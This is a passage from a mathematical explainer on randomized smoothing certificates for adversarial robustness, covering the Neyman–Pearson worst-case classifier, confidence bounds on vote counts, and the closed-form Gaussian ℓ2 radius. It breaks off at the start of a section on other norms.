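# Neyman–Pearson certificates for randomized smoothing under arbitrary additive noise

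## What a smoothed classifier is and what its certificate promises

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that small changes to an input cannot change a classifier's answer. It runs an existing classifier on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common class. One can use that class's share of the results to compute a distance within which no change to the input alters the answer. The computation uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. It doesn't depend on how the classifier works, and in principle it applies to any noise that has a probability density.

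An attacker can usually make a neural network misclassify an image by adding an adversarial perturbation, a change too small for a person to notice. Many defences trained networks to resist known attacks, but stronger attacks later broke most of them. A certified defence instead proves, for a given input, that no perturbation below some size changes the prediction, whatever attack produced it. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed smoothing as a certified defence, but their guarantee understated the true robustness. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the first guarantee for Gaussian noise that cannot be improved without knowing more about the classifier, and their procedure is still the standard one.

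### Measuring a perturbation

A perturbation is a vector δ with one entry for each number in the input, and whether it is small depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. For δ = (3, −4, 0), these norms are 7, 5 and 4.

The choice of norm determines which attacks the certificate covers. A limit on the ℓ∞ norm lets an attacker alter every pixel slightly, while a limit on the ℓ1 norm caps the total change across all pixels. Cohen and colleagues note that, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 perturbation of size 1 could change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8. One can convert a certificate from one norm to another, but the result is often much weaker. A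 colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 entries, so an ℓ2 certificate of size 1 guarantees an ℓ∞ certificate of only 1/388, which is less than a single brightness level.

### The smoothed classifier

The base classifier f maps an input to one of a finite set of classes. Nothing else about it matters to the theory: f may be a network of any design, a pipeline of several models, or a function that is itself random. The noise density q is the probability density of the noise ε, and it is the same at every input. The smoothed classifier g is then

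g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, with ε drawn from q.

The probability of that winning class is the top-class probability p.

When an adversary adds δ to x, the cloud of noisy points that f classifies moves by δ and keeps its shape, so we also call δ the shift. The base classifier can give different answers at x and x + δ, however close they are. But the clouds around x and x + δ overlap heavily if δ is small compared with the noise, and f gives the same answers wherever they overlap. This limits how many votes the winning class can lose, and certification computes that limit.

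The guarantee holds even if f classifies noisy inputs poorly, but it is then seldom useful. The noise is usually far larger than the perturbations it guards against, and images with that much noise look unlike those in an ordinary training set. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified robustness falls sharply when f is trained only on clean images.

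### What the certificate promises

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the promise must allow for sampling error. The promise is that, with probability at least 1 − α over the noise the procedure draws, if the procedure returns a class and a radius R, then g(x + δ) is that class for every δ with norm below R.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, and the base classifier may remain as fragile as before. It holds only for the input x, so each new image needs its own computation, and only for perturbations measured in the norm in which R is stated. The failure probability α comes from the random noise samples used to estimate p and does not depend on the attacker. If the estimate of p is sound, the certificate covers every δ with norm below R at once.

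In deployment, a program can only approximate g by taking a vote over a limited number of noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues therefore use a separate prediction routine that may abstain and that returns a class other than g(x) with probability at most α. They point out that an attacker working just inside the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie, which makes the routine abstain often.

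A certificate does not guarantee that the prediction is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a classifier that favours one fixed class with probability 0.75 at every input. Every input then receives a certificate, even though the classifier is useless. They add that an image an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate for the wrong class. This is not a flaw in the mathematics, but it limits what a user can conclude from a large R.

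### Why one half is the threshold

The prediction stays the same under a shift as long as the winning class remains more probable than every other class. Probabilities sum to 1, so if the winning class has probability p, no other class can have more than 1 − p. The standard treatment therefore avoids tracking every class by assuming that a single rival has all the remaining probability. This reduces the problem to two classes, and in that case the winning class stays ahead exactly when its probability stays above 1/2.

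Let β(p) be the lowest probability that the winning class can have after the shift δ, over all base classifiers that give it probability p before the shift. The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the classifier that attains β(p). If β(p) > 1/2, the prediction holds under δ. The certified radius is a size below which every δ meets this condition.

Merging the rival classes into one can weaken the certificate. If the winner has probability 0.45 and eleven other classes have 0.05 each, the winner is nine times as likely as any rival, but the two-class argument gives no certificate because 0.45 is below one half. Cohen and colleagues merge the rivals because, in their experiments, the votes that missed the top class mostly went to one runner-up, which makes 1 − p a fairly close bound on the runner-up's probability. One could instead estimate the runner-up's probability separately, but doing so for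 each of c classes means dividing the failure probability α by c, which loosens each estimate. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reduces that penalty by sorting the classes into three groups (the top class, the second, and all the rest). Most work still uses 1 − p, as do the sections that follow.

### From votes to a bound on p

The procedure of Cohen and colleagues, which they call CERTIFY, runs in these steps:

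1. Draw a small sample of noisy copies of x, run f on each, and note the most frequent class. This is only a guess at the winner.
2. Draw a fresh, much larger sample of n noisy copies and count the number k that f assigns to the guessed class.
3. From k and n, compute a lower confidence bound on the probability of that class, one that exceeds the true value with probability at most α.
4. If the bound is at most 1/2, abstain. Otherwise return the class together with the radius that the bound implies.

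Their settings are 100 copies for the guess, n = 100,000 for the count, and α = 0.001.

The second sample has to be fresh because step 1 picks the class with the highest count, so estimating that class's probability from the same draws would tend to overestimate it. If step 1 picks the wrong class, the procedure almost always abstains, because a class that is not the true winner has probability at most 1/2, and the bound in step 3 then rises above 1/2 with probability at most α.

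Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. Each noisy copy is independently classified as the guessed class with the same unknown probability, so k follows a binomial distribution. The bound is the probability at which a count of k or more would happen a fraction α of the time. Software computes it as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to perceptual hashes (short fingerprints for matching images), uses the same two samples and the same formula.

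If a class receives 90,000 of 100,000 votes, its raw share is 0.9 and the lower bound on its true probability at α = 0.001 is about 0.897. If the true probability were that low, a count at least this high would occur in about one of every thousand runs. Other counts give less favorable bounds at the same α.

| Votes for the guessed class | Raw share | Lower bound | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 of 100,000 | 0.900 | 0.897 | certifies |
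| 90 of 100 | 0.900 | 0.775 | certifies a smaller radius |
| 50,400 of 100,000 | 0.504 | 0.499 | abstains |
| 100 of 100 | 1.000 | 0.933 | certifies |
| 100,000 of 100,000 | 1.000 | 0.99993 | certifies the largest possible radius |

From here on p stands for this lower bound. The substitution is safe because a higher top-class probability never shortens the radius.

The last row of the table shows how the sample size limits the radius. Even if f returns the same class everywhere, so that g is robust at any distance, p cannot exceed 0.99993 with 100,000 samples. Under Gaussian noise, this caps the radius at about 3.8 standard deviations. The bound is also slightly looser than necessary. Voráček (2024) explains in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that because a count can take only n + 1 values, the real failure rate is below α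 for most values of the true probability. He removes this slack by adding a random element to the bound. The gain is largest for probabilities near 1, which give the largest radii.

### Certified accuracy

Researchers evaluate a smoothed classifier on a test set by its certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Abstentions and robust but wrong answers both count as failures, so the constant classifier above gets no credit for inputs it misclassifies.

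On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues reached 57% certified accuracy at radius 0 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5. This fell to 46% at ℓ2 radius 0.5, 29% at 1.5, and zero at 2.0. It reached zero because sampling caps the certified radius at 3.8 standard deviations, which is 1.9 here. More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy at small ones. Doubling the standard deviation lowered certified accuracy at radius 0 to 44%, but it was still 19% at radius 2.0 and 12% at 3.0.

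These figures are approximate because each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false. With the correction given in the same paper, a reported 49% on its 500 test images becomes a true certified accuracy of at least about 48%, with 99.9% confidence, so the approximation makes little difference.

Better base classifiers have since raised certified accuracy. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) report 51.6% at radius 0.5 for a vision transformer that classifies each noisy image after a separate model has removed much of the noise.

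### What sampling costs

Nearly all the computing time goes to running f on noisy copies. On a single graphics card, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image and 15 seconds to certify a small CIFAR-10 image. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *RRISE* that, at that ImageNet rate, certifying the 50,000 images they take as the full ImageNet task would take over 1,500 hours. Prediction alone is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds for 100 copies of an ImageNet image.

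*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a certified network that needs no sampling, objects that smoothing takes so much computation that most evaluations have been limited to 1,000 images or fewer. It adds that smoothing can certify an input falsely, and that lowering this risk takes far more samples. The first objection is fair, but the second is weaker than it looks, because the sample size needed for a given precision grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, where α is the failure probability. Cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million roughly doubles the number of samples needed.

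The most direct way to reduce computation is to draw fewer samples and accept a smaller radius. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* on LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images. They paired harmful requests with noisy images and had a second model sort the replies into harmful and harmless, which gave them two classes to certify. With 100 samples they obtained about half the average radius that 10,000 gave, and lost about 15% of the certified accuracy. Running 100 samples took 2.8 seconds on four graphics cards, compared with 38 seconds for 1,000. Voráček instead uses confidence bounds that remain valid after every draw, so sampling can stop as soon as an input has clearly passed or failed at the radius of interest, and the guarantee for each input still holds.

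Larger savings in computation weaken the guarantee. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict p from the clean image in one pass, then subtract a safety margin set on held-out data. Certified accuracy at radius 0 came within 0.84 percentage points of the result from 10,000 samples, and after 50,000 to 100,000 inputs the method had saved as much computation as its training used. But the main comparison allowed a failure probability of 0.25 rather than 0.001, and the guarantee holds only on average over inputs that resemble the held-out data.

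Zargarbashi and colleagues make a similar tradeoff more openly. A test on one noisy copy decides whether to approve an input, and calibration keeps the share of inputs approved despite a changed prediction below 5% on average. The process takes 51 passes, 50 of them for the label, compared with 2,000 for the ordinary method. For a standard ImageNet network, certified accuracy dropped from 56% to 49% at radius 0.14, and from 48% to 28% at radius 0.5. The error rate can also exceed 5% for some classes.

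Lin and colleagues replace the noisy passes with samples from an approximate distribution of the network's outputs under noise, which they derive by treating the network as roughly linear near x. This is up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. The Clopper–Pearson bound then covers the error from sampling the approximation, but not the difference between the approximation and the real network. A certificate for the real network must account for both errors.

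## The worst-case classifier for any noise density

Computing β(p) for a given shift δ requires finding the worst-case classifier. Of all classifiers that return the winning class with probability at least p under the original noise, this one returns it least often after the shift.

It helps to measure each noisy point z from the clean input x. Before the shift z has density q(z), and after it z has density q(z − δ). Let h(z) be the probability that a classifier returns the winning class at x + z. For a deterministic classifier h(z) is 0 or 1, and for one with randomness of its own it can lie in between. Then

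β(p) = the minimum of ∫ h(z) q(z − δ) dz, over all h with values from 0 to 1 and ∫ h(z) q(z) dz ≥ p.

Here h can be any function on a space with one dimension for each entry of the input, which rules out a direct search. But both integrals just add up contributions from separate points, so one can weigh each point on its own. Returning the winning class near z adds probability in proportion to q(z) before the shift and to q(z − δ) after it. The likelihood ratio

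L(z) = q(z − δ) / q(z)

works like a price. It is the amount of shifted probability that comes with each unit of clean probability at z. To reach p units of clean probability at the lowest total price, one takes the points with the lowest L first and stops at p. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, treat this as a fractional knapsack problem, the classic puzzle of filling a bag with goods that one may cut to size.

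### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved the same problem for statistical tests in 1933. An observer sees one random draw z and must decide whether it came from a null distribution or an alternative. Rejecting the null when it is true is a false alarm. The power of a test is its probability of rejecting the null when the alternative is true. Their lemma gives the most powerful test among those with a false-alarm rate of at most some fixed level. This test rejects the null where the ratio of the alternative density to the null density is above a threshold, which is set so that the false-alarm rate equals the allowed level.

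Ronald Fisher's earlier theory of significance tests had only one hypothesis, so it offered no way to trade one kind of error against the other. Neyman and Pearson started on the question around 1927. Neyman later recalled that the key step came to him one evening in his laboratory in Warsaw. By then the two men had spent about five years on the problem, and he admitted that it had come to look trivial.

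Each part of the testing problem has a counterpart in smoothing:

| Statistical test | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|
| Null distribution | Noise around the clean input, with density q(z) |
| Alternative distribution | Noise after the shift, with density q(z − δ) |
| Rejecting the null | Returning a class other than the winner |
| False-alarm rate | Probability of another class on the clean input, at most 1 − p |
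| Power | Probability of another class after the shift |
| Miss rate (1 minus power) | Probability of the winning class after the shift |

β(p) is the miss rate of the best test whose false-alarm rate is 1 − p, and the worst-case classifier is the best detector of the shift at that rate. If one noisy point carries little evidence about whether an adversary has added δ, then adding δ cannot change any classifier's class probabilities by much, so the certificate can be computed without knowing how f works.

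The proof takes a few lines. Let h* be a classifier with clean probability exactly p that returns the winning class wherever L < t and another class wherever L > t, for some threshold t. Let h be any competitor with clean probability at least p. Then at every point z,

(h(z) − h*(z)) · (q(z − δ) − t q(z)) ≥ 0.

Where L < t, the second factor is negative, and the first cannot be positive because h* is already 1. Where L > t, the second factor is positive, and the first cannot be negative because h* is 0. Where L = t, the second factor is zero. Integrating over all z gives

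(shifted probability of h) − (shifted probability of h*) ≥ t · (clean probability of h − p) ≥ 0.

Therefore, no competitor can fall below h*. Cohen and colleagues reach the same inequality by splitting the integral into the region where L ≤ t and the rest. The argument holds whatever the dimension, the shape of q or the norm of δ. h* is also almost unique, because a competitor can match it only if the product above is zero almost everywhere. The two must then agree wherever L differs from t, apart from a set of probability zero.

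If a noise density is zero in places, the shifted noise may reach points that the clean noise never does. L is infinite at those points, and h* returns another class there. This leaves the clean probability unchanged, while the adversary gains all the probability that the shifted noise places on those points.

### How p fixes the threshold, and what to do with ties

The threshold t is the p-quantile of L under the clean noise, which is the smallest t for which the region L ≤ t has clean probability at least p. A larger p means a higher threshold, and the points that the worst-case classifier includes last add the most probability under the shifted noise per unit of clean probability.

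A jump occurs when a likelihood-ratio level set, the set of points where L takes one given value, has positive probability. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, exclude this by assuming that every level set has probability zero. Gaussian noise satisfies the assumption for any nonzero shift, but Laplace and uniform noise do not, because their ratios are constant over whole regions. If the level set at t takes the total past p, the worst-case classifier keeps the winning class on only a fraction of it:

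fraction = (p − P(L < t)) / P(L = t),

with both probabilities under the clean noise. Every part of the level set has the same price, so it doesn't matter which part the classifier keeps.

A classifier with its own randomness can do this by returning the winning class with that probability at each point of the level set. A deterministic classifier can split the set in two instead, because a region can be divided into parts of any desired probability when the noise has a density. Knowing that f is deterministic therefore does not improve the certificate. Discrete data are different because a single point can hold a large share of the probability, and a deterministic classifier must assign the whole point to one class. Delattre and colleagues allow fractional values for discrete data only for the proof. The resulting bound holds for every actual classifier, though a deterministic one may not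 attain it.

When there is a tie, counting the whole level set as if the classifier kept it gives a value that is at least β(p) and usually larger, so a program that does this may certify shifts that change the prediction. Leaving the level set out gives a value that is too low, which is safe but may leave some shifts uncertified that could have been certified.

### The quantile formula

The shifted probability of h* is the integral of h*(z) q(z − δ). Wherever h* is positive, one can rewrite q(z − δ) as L(z) q(z), so β(p) is also the average of h*(z) L(z) under the clean noise. Since h* keeps the lowest p share of the values of L, this average adds up exactly those values. Let Q(u) be the quantile function of L under the clean noise: the value that L stays at or below with probability u. Then

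β(p) = ∫₀ᵖ Q(u) du.

Ties need no special treatment. A level set of positive probability makes Q constant on an interval, and stopping the integral inside that interval splits the tie correctly.

The problem about all functions on a d-dimensional space is now a problem about the distribution of one number, L(z), when z is clean noise. Two noise densities with the same distribution of L have the same β(p). Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that the worst-case bound depends on the base classifier only through its average under noise at x. We can calculate the distribution of L in a few steps for some noises, but can only estimate it from samples for others.

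The formula also shows that β is convex, because the slope of β at p is the threshold Q(p), which never decreases. β starts at zero and never exceeds p. These properties match a result about the trade-off function, which is the lowest miss rate available at each false-alarm rate. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) proves that a function on the interval from 0 to 1 is a trade-off function for some pair of distributions exactly when it is convex, continuous, non-increasing and no greater than 1 − x. Since β(p) is the trade-off function at 1 − p, β is also convex and continuous, but it is non-decreasing and no greater than p. Because β never decreases, it is safe to use a lower confidence bound for p.

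There is a second way to write β(p) that helps when one knows the threshold only roughly. For any t ≥ 0,

β(p) ≥ t p − E[(t − L)₊],

where the average is under the clean noise and (t − L)₊ means t − L where that is positive and zero elsewhere. The right-hand side is a straight line in p that lies below the curve β, and it touches the curve at p when t is the p-quantile of L. An error in t therefore lowers the bound but cannot make it false, as long as the average itself is right. The average is a rescaled hockey-stick divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. It is standard in differential privacy, the theory of how much a published result can reveal about one person's data. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses this form because privacy researchers already have numerical methods for combining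 several sources of randomness. It needs them to certify against an adversary who alters both the training data and the test input.

### A worked example with four regions

Suppose that the noise falls into four regions, with L constant on each. The table lists them from the lowest ratio to the highest.

| Region | Clean probability | Shifted probability | L | Running clean total | β at that total |
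|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For p = 0.8, the worst-case classifier keeps the winning class on all of A and B, which have total probability 0.7, and on half of C, which adds 0.1. After the shift, the winning class has probability β(0.8) = 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.45, which is below 1/2, so there is no certificate. For p = 0.9, the classifier keeps the winning class on all of C as well, and β(0.9) = 0.6, which certifies the shift. Between these values, β rises at the slope of region C, which is 1.5, and reaches 1/2 at p = 0.7 + 0.2/1.5, or about 0.833. Every base classifier with p above this threshold is safe against this shift.

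The same numbers also describe a test with a false-alarm rate of 0.2. The best such test raises the alarm always in D and half the time in C. Its false-alarm rate is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, its power is 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55, and its miss probability is 0.45. A program that counted all of region C at p = 0.8 would report 0.6 instead of 0.45 and issue a false certificate.

In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) turned this calculation into a general algorithm. They divide the space into regions of constant likelihood ratio, sort the regions, and fill them in order until the clean probability reaches p, splitting the last one if necessary. Their ratio is clean over shifted, the inverse of the one used here, so they start with the highest values. Their proof first replaces the classifier's output in each region with its average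 there. This changes neither the clean nor the shifted probability, and it reduces an unknown function to one unknown number per region. In *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023) describe the result as a linear program that a greedy method solves exactly, and trace the discrete form of the lemma to a 1950 paper by Tocher.

Lee and colleagues needed the algorithm for attacks that change a limited number of pixel values by any amount. Their noise keeps each value with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with a random different one. For an ImageNet image this could produce over 20 billion regions, although far fewer are non-empty when the attack changes only a few values. They computed the smallest p that certifies each attack size, the equivalent of 0.833 above, instead of computing β(p) for each image. This took about four days per attack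 size and noise setting, but the result applies to every model and every image of that resolution. For MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, it took less than a second.

The example also shows why one cannot certify the parts of an input separately. If the noise on two parts is independent, L is the product of the two parts' ratios, so a point with a low ratio in one part can have a high ratio overall. Take two parts, each with two noise regions that have clean probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and shifted probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. With p = 0.85, a shift in either part alone leaves the winning class with a probability of at least 0.55. A shift in both can leave it with only 0.475, so two separate certificates can both hold while a joint attack succeeds. Delattre and colleagues prove the general result for inputs that combine text with an image, where separate thresholds on the text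 and the image usually cannot describe the worst-case region.

### From β(p) to a certified radius

So far δ has been one fixed shift, and β(p) depends on δ as well as on p. Written out in full, the certified radius is

R = the largest r for which β(p) > 1/2 for every δ with ‖δ‖ < r.

The lemma gives the exact worst case for each δ but doesn't identify the worst δ, so one must still search over directions. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, warn that checking a single direction gives only an upper bound on R, because another direction may give a smaller radius. The bound is exact when the noise and the norm are symmetric enough to identify the worst direction in advance. They state the condition in terms of the rival class, requiring their growth function to stay below 1/2. This function is the highest probability that a region of clean probability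 1 − p can reach after the shift, which equals 1 − β(p).

If the noise density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm is concave, a longer shift in a fixed direction does at least as much damage as a shorter one, so only the longest shifts need checking. On any line parallel to δ, the ratio L never decreases in the direction of the shift, so the worst-case classifier returns the winning class up to some point and then stops. Shifting the noise further in that direction cannot raise that classifier's probability of returning the winning class, so β(p) cannot rise.

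For other densities, a longer shift can give a larger β(p). Suppose one-dimensional noise is uniform over ten intervals of length 1, with gaps of length 1 between them. A shift of 1 moves all the noise to places that the clean noise never reaches, so β(p) is zero. A shift of 2 lines up nine of the ten intervals again, so β(p) = p − 0.1. With p = 0.9, the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same under a shift of 2 but could change under a shift of 1. The definition of R therefore has to require the condition for every shift below r.

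The threshold of 1/2 comes from majority voting, and other decision rules need other thresholds. Delattre and colleagues certify a safety filter that flags an input as unsafe when its smoothed score exceeds a small threshold τ, so the condition becomes β(p) > τ. In the four-region example, τ = 0.2 lowers the required p from 0.833 to 0.55. Lowering τ makes the filter harder to evade but also makes it flag more harmless inputs.

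#### What tightness means

A radius is tight if no larger radius can be certified from p alone. With two classes, the radius R defined above is always tight. If β(p) < 1/2 for some shift, the worst-case classifier for that shift is a possible base classifier that has the observed probability p and whose smoothed prediction changes under the shift. A method that uses only p cannot rule out this classifier, so it cannot validly certify the shift.

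The worst-case classifier differs from one shift to the next, however, and a real network is unlikely to be the worst case for any of them. The certificate is tight over the whole set of classifiers that share p, but a particular model can be much more robust than its certificate guarantees. Lee and colleagues measured the gap on MNIST by trying every possible change to one or two pixels. With one changed pixel, the model was robust and correct on 95.4% of images, and the certificate covered 92.1%. With two, the figures were 92.6% and 77.4%.

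Earlier certificates were looser because they used less of the distribution of L. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) describes how certificates developed. The first guarantees came from differential privacy, followed by tighter but still not optimal ones based on the Rényi divergence. Cohen and colleagues then used hypothesis testing to derive the optimal radius for Gaussian noise. Other researchers recast certification as a convex optimization problem that bounds the shifted probability using a divergence. This bound is not tight for most divergences, but hockey-stick divergences recover the optimal certificate in general.

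In the four-region example, cruder summaries of the two distributions raise the p needed for certification. Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event, is 0.4 here. Knowing only this distance, we can conclude that the winning class loses at most 0.4, so p must exceed 0.9. If we instead know only that L never exceeds 4, the kind of bound a basic privacy guarantee provides, the other classes' combined probability can grow at most fourfold, so p must exceed 0.875. With the full distribution of L, p need only exceed 0.833. Dong and colleagues cite a theorem of Blackwell which implies that the trade-off function always contains at least as much information as any divergence that cannot increase when the data are processed.

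### A separate bound on the runner-up

The condition β(p) > 1/2 assumes that a single rival holds all the remaining probability. If one has a lower bound p₁ on the winner and a separate upper bound p₂ on every other class, the same function β covers both. After the shift, the winner has at least β(p₁). Each rival leaves at least 1 − p₂ to the other classes on the clean input, so those classes together keep at least β(1 − p₂), and the rival has at most 1 − β(1 − p₂). The winner stays ahead of every rival if

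β(p₁) + β(1 − p₂) > 1.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* proves a condition of this form for general randomized procedures, stated in terms of hockey-stick divergences. Setting p₂ = 1 − p₁ recovers β(p₁) > 1/2.

In the four-region example, p₁ = 0.8 failed the two-class test because β(0.8) = 0.45. If no rival has probability above 0.05, then β(0.95) = 0.8 and the sum β(0.8) + β(0.95) is 1.25, which certifies the shift. The winner's probability may drop to 0.45, but no rival's can rise above 0.2. Any p₂ below about 0.133 is enough.

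Cohen and colleagues show for Gaussian noise that this version is also tight, provided that p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1. Their construction assigns the points where L is lowest to the winner, those where it is highest to the runner-up, and the rest to the remaining classes. The condition keeps the winner's and runner-up's regions from overlapping. It isn't restrictive, because when the bounds sum to more than 1, one can replace p₂ with 1 − p₁ and get a larger radius. The same construction works for any density once one splits ties as above.

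### Classifiers that output scores

Many networks return a score for each class, usually between 0 and 1, as well as a label. One can then define the smoothed classifier by the average score under noise instead of by a vote. The lemma covers this case because its proof allows h(z) to be any number from 0 to 1. If the winning class has average score m on the clean input, its average score after the shift is at least β(m).

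This bound can be very pessimistic. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network whose score for the top class is 0.55 at every noisy point. If the score is 0.55 everywhere, the average stays at 0.55 under any perturbation. But the bound uses only the average, so it has to allow for the worst case with that average, which scores 1 on a region of probability 0.55 and 0 elsewhere. For the four-region shift, the bound is therefore only β(0.55) = 0.2.

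Their remedy is to use the whole distribution of scores. For each level s, let p(s) be the clean probability that the score is at least s. Whether the score reaches s is a yes-or-no question, so the lemma applies to it directly, and after the shift the probability is at least β(p(s)). Adding up over all levels gives

average score after the shift ≥ ∫₀¹ β(p(s)) ds.

Kumar and colleagues use Gaussian noise and a finite list of levels, but the version of the lemma their proof uses holds for any two densities. In their worst case, the score falls in steps as L rises.

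Because β is convex, this bound is never lower than β(m), sampling error aside, and it can be much higher. Suppose the score is 0.9 on half of the noise and 0.6 on the other half, averaging 0.75. Under the four-region shift, the average alone guarantees only β(0.75) = 0.375, which is too low for a certificate. The distribution gives a higher bound. Every point scores at least 0.6, and a set of clean probability 0.5 scores 0.3 more, so the guarantee is 0.6 + 0.3 × β(0.5) = 0.65. If the scores sum to 1 across the classes, any rival class scores at most 0.35.

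The method has to estimate p(s) at many levels from one set of samples. Kumar and colleagues use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error at all levels at once. With 100,000 samples and a failure probability of 0.001, the error is at most about 0.006, roughly twice the gap between a vote share of 0.9 and its lower confidence bound. Even so, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the method certified significantly larger radii than the average score alone.

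## Gaussian noise: a flat decision boundary and a closed-form radius

With Gaussian noise, every step from the likelihood ratio to the certified radius has an exact formula. The noise has independent entries with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so for an input with d entries its density is

q(z) = (2πσ²)^(−d/2) exp(−‖z‖₂² / 2σ²).

### From the likelihood ratio to a half-space

The shifted density has z − δ in place of z, and the constant in front cancels when one density is divided by the other. Taking logarithms gives

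log L(z) = (‖z‖₂² − ‖z − δ‖₂²) / 2σ² = δ·z / σ² − ‖δ‖₂² / 2σ².

The squared terms in z also cancel, which leaves a linear function of z. L therefore depends on z only through δ·z. Each likelihood-ratio level set is a plane perpendicular to δ (a hyperplane in more than three dimensions), and L increases in the direction of δ. The worst-case classifier assigns the winning class to the points with the lowest L first, so it returns that class in the half-space behind one such plane and another class beyond it. A single plane has probability zero under Gaussian noise, so no ties need to be split.

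The position of the plane follows from p. Under the clean noise, the distance of z along the shift, δ·z/‖δ‖₂, is a one-dimensional Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, whatever the value of d. Let Φ(a) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is at most a, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. The half-space with clean probability p is then

δ·z / ‖δ‖₂ ≤ σΦ⁻¹(p).

After the shift, the same distance has mean ‖δ‖₂ and still has standard deviation σ. The probability that it stays behind the plane is

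β(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

The quantile formula gives the same answer. With s = ‖δ‖₂/σ, the u-quantile of L is exp(sΦ⁻¹(u) − s²/2), and its integral from 0 to p is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s).

### The radius

Φ exceeds 1/2 exactly when its argument is positive, so β(p) > 1/2 when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p). The certified ℓ2 radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

For p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. A shift of length 0.5 leaves the winning class with a probability of at least 0.61. A shift of length 0.8 could reduce it to 0.375, which would change the prediction. If 0.9 is the raw share of votes, the confidence bound lowers the radius to 0.63 with 100,000 votes and to 0.38 with 100.

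The radius grows slowly as p approaches 1. Doubling it from 0.64 to 1.28 at the same σ requires the base classifier to reduce its share of other answers from 10% to about 0.5%. The radius has no upper limit in principle, because the Gaussian density is positive everywhere, so p = 1 would mean that f returns the winning class at almost every point in space. For fixed p, the radius is proportional to σ, but more noise usually lowers p.

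The formula doesn't contain d, but larger images can still have larger certified radii, which matters because an ℓ2 perturbation of a given size is less visible in them. Cohen and colleagues show this with a construction. Suppose a classifier works on small images with noise of standard deviation σ. To classify an image with twice the height and width, one can average each two-by-two block of pixels and run the small classifier on the result. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the large image can take noise of 2σ and produce the same votes, which doubles its certified radius.

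#### With a bound on the runner-up

The general condition with a lower bound p₁ on the winner and an upper bound p₂ on every rival was β(p₁) + β(1 − p₂) > 1. For Gaussian noise, the winner keeps at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), while a rival can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). The winner stays ahead as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

When p₂ = 1 − p₁, this reduces to the two-class radius σΦ⁻¹(p₁), because Φ⁻¹(1 − p₁) = −Φ⁻¹(p₁). If the winning class has probability 0.9 and every other class has at most 0.02, the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.83 instead of 0.64. At the same σ, the radius is 0.38 for the earlier example with no two-class certificate, where the winning class has probability 0.45 and the eleven other classes have 0.05 each.

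### The certified set in three norms

β(p) depends on δ only through its ℓ2 length, because Gaussian noise looks the same in every direction. No search for the worst direction is needed, and every shift shorter than R is safe.

Any shift longer than R changes the smoothed prediction of the half-space classifier that is the worst case for that shift. The certified set is therefore an ℓ2 ball of radius R, as Cohen and colleagues prove, except that shifts of length exactly R can produce a tie.

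The radii in the other two norms follow from the largest ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls that fit inside this ball:

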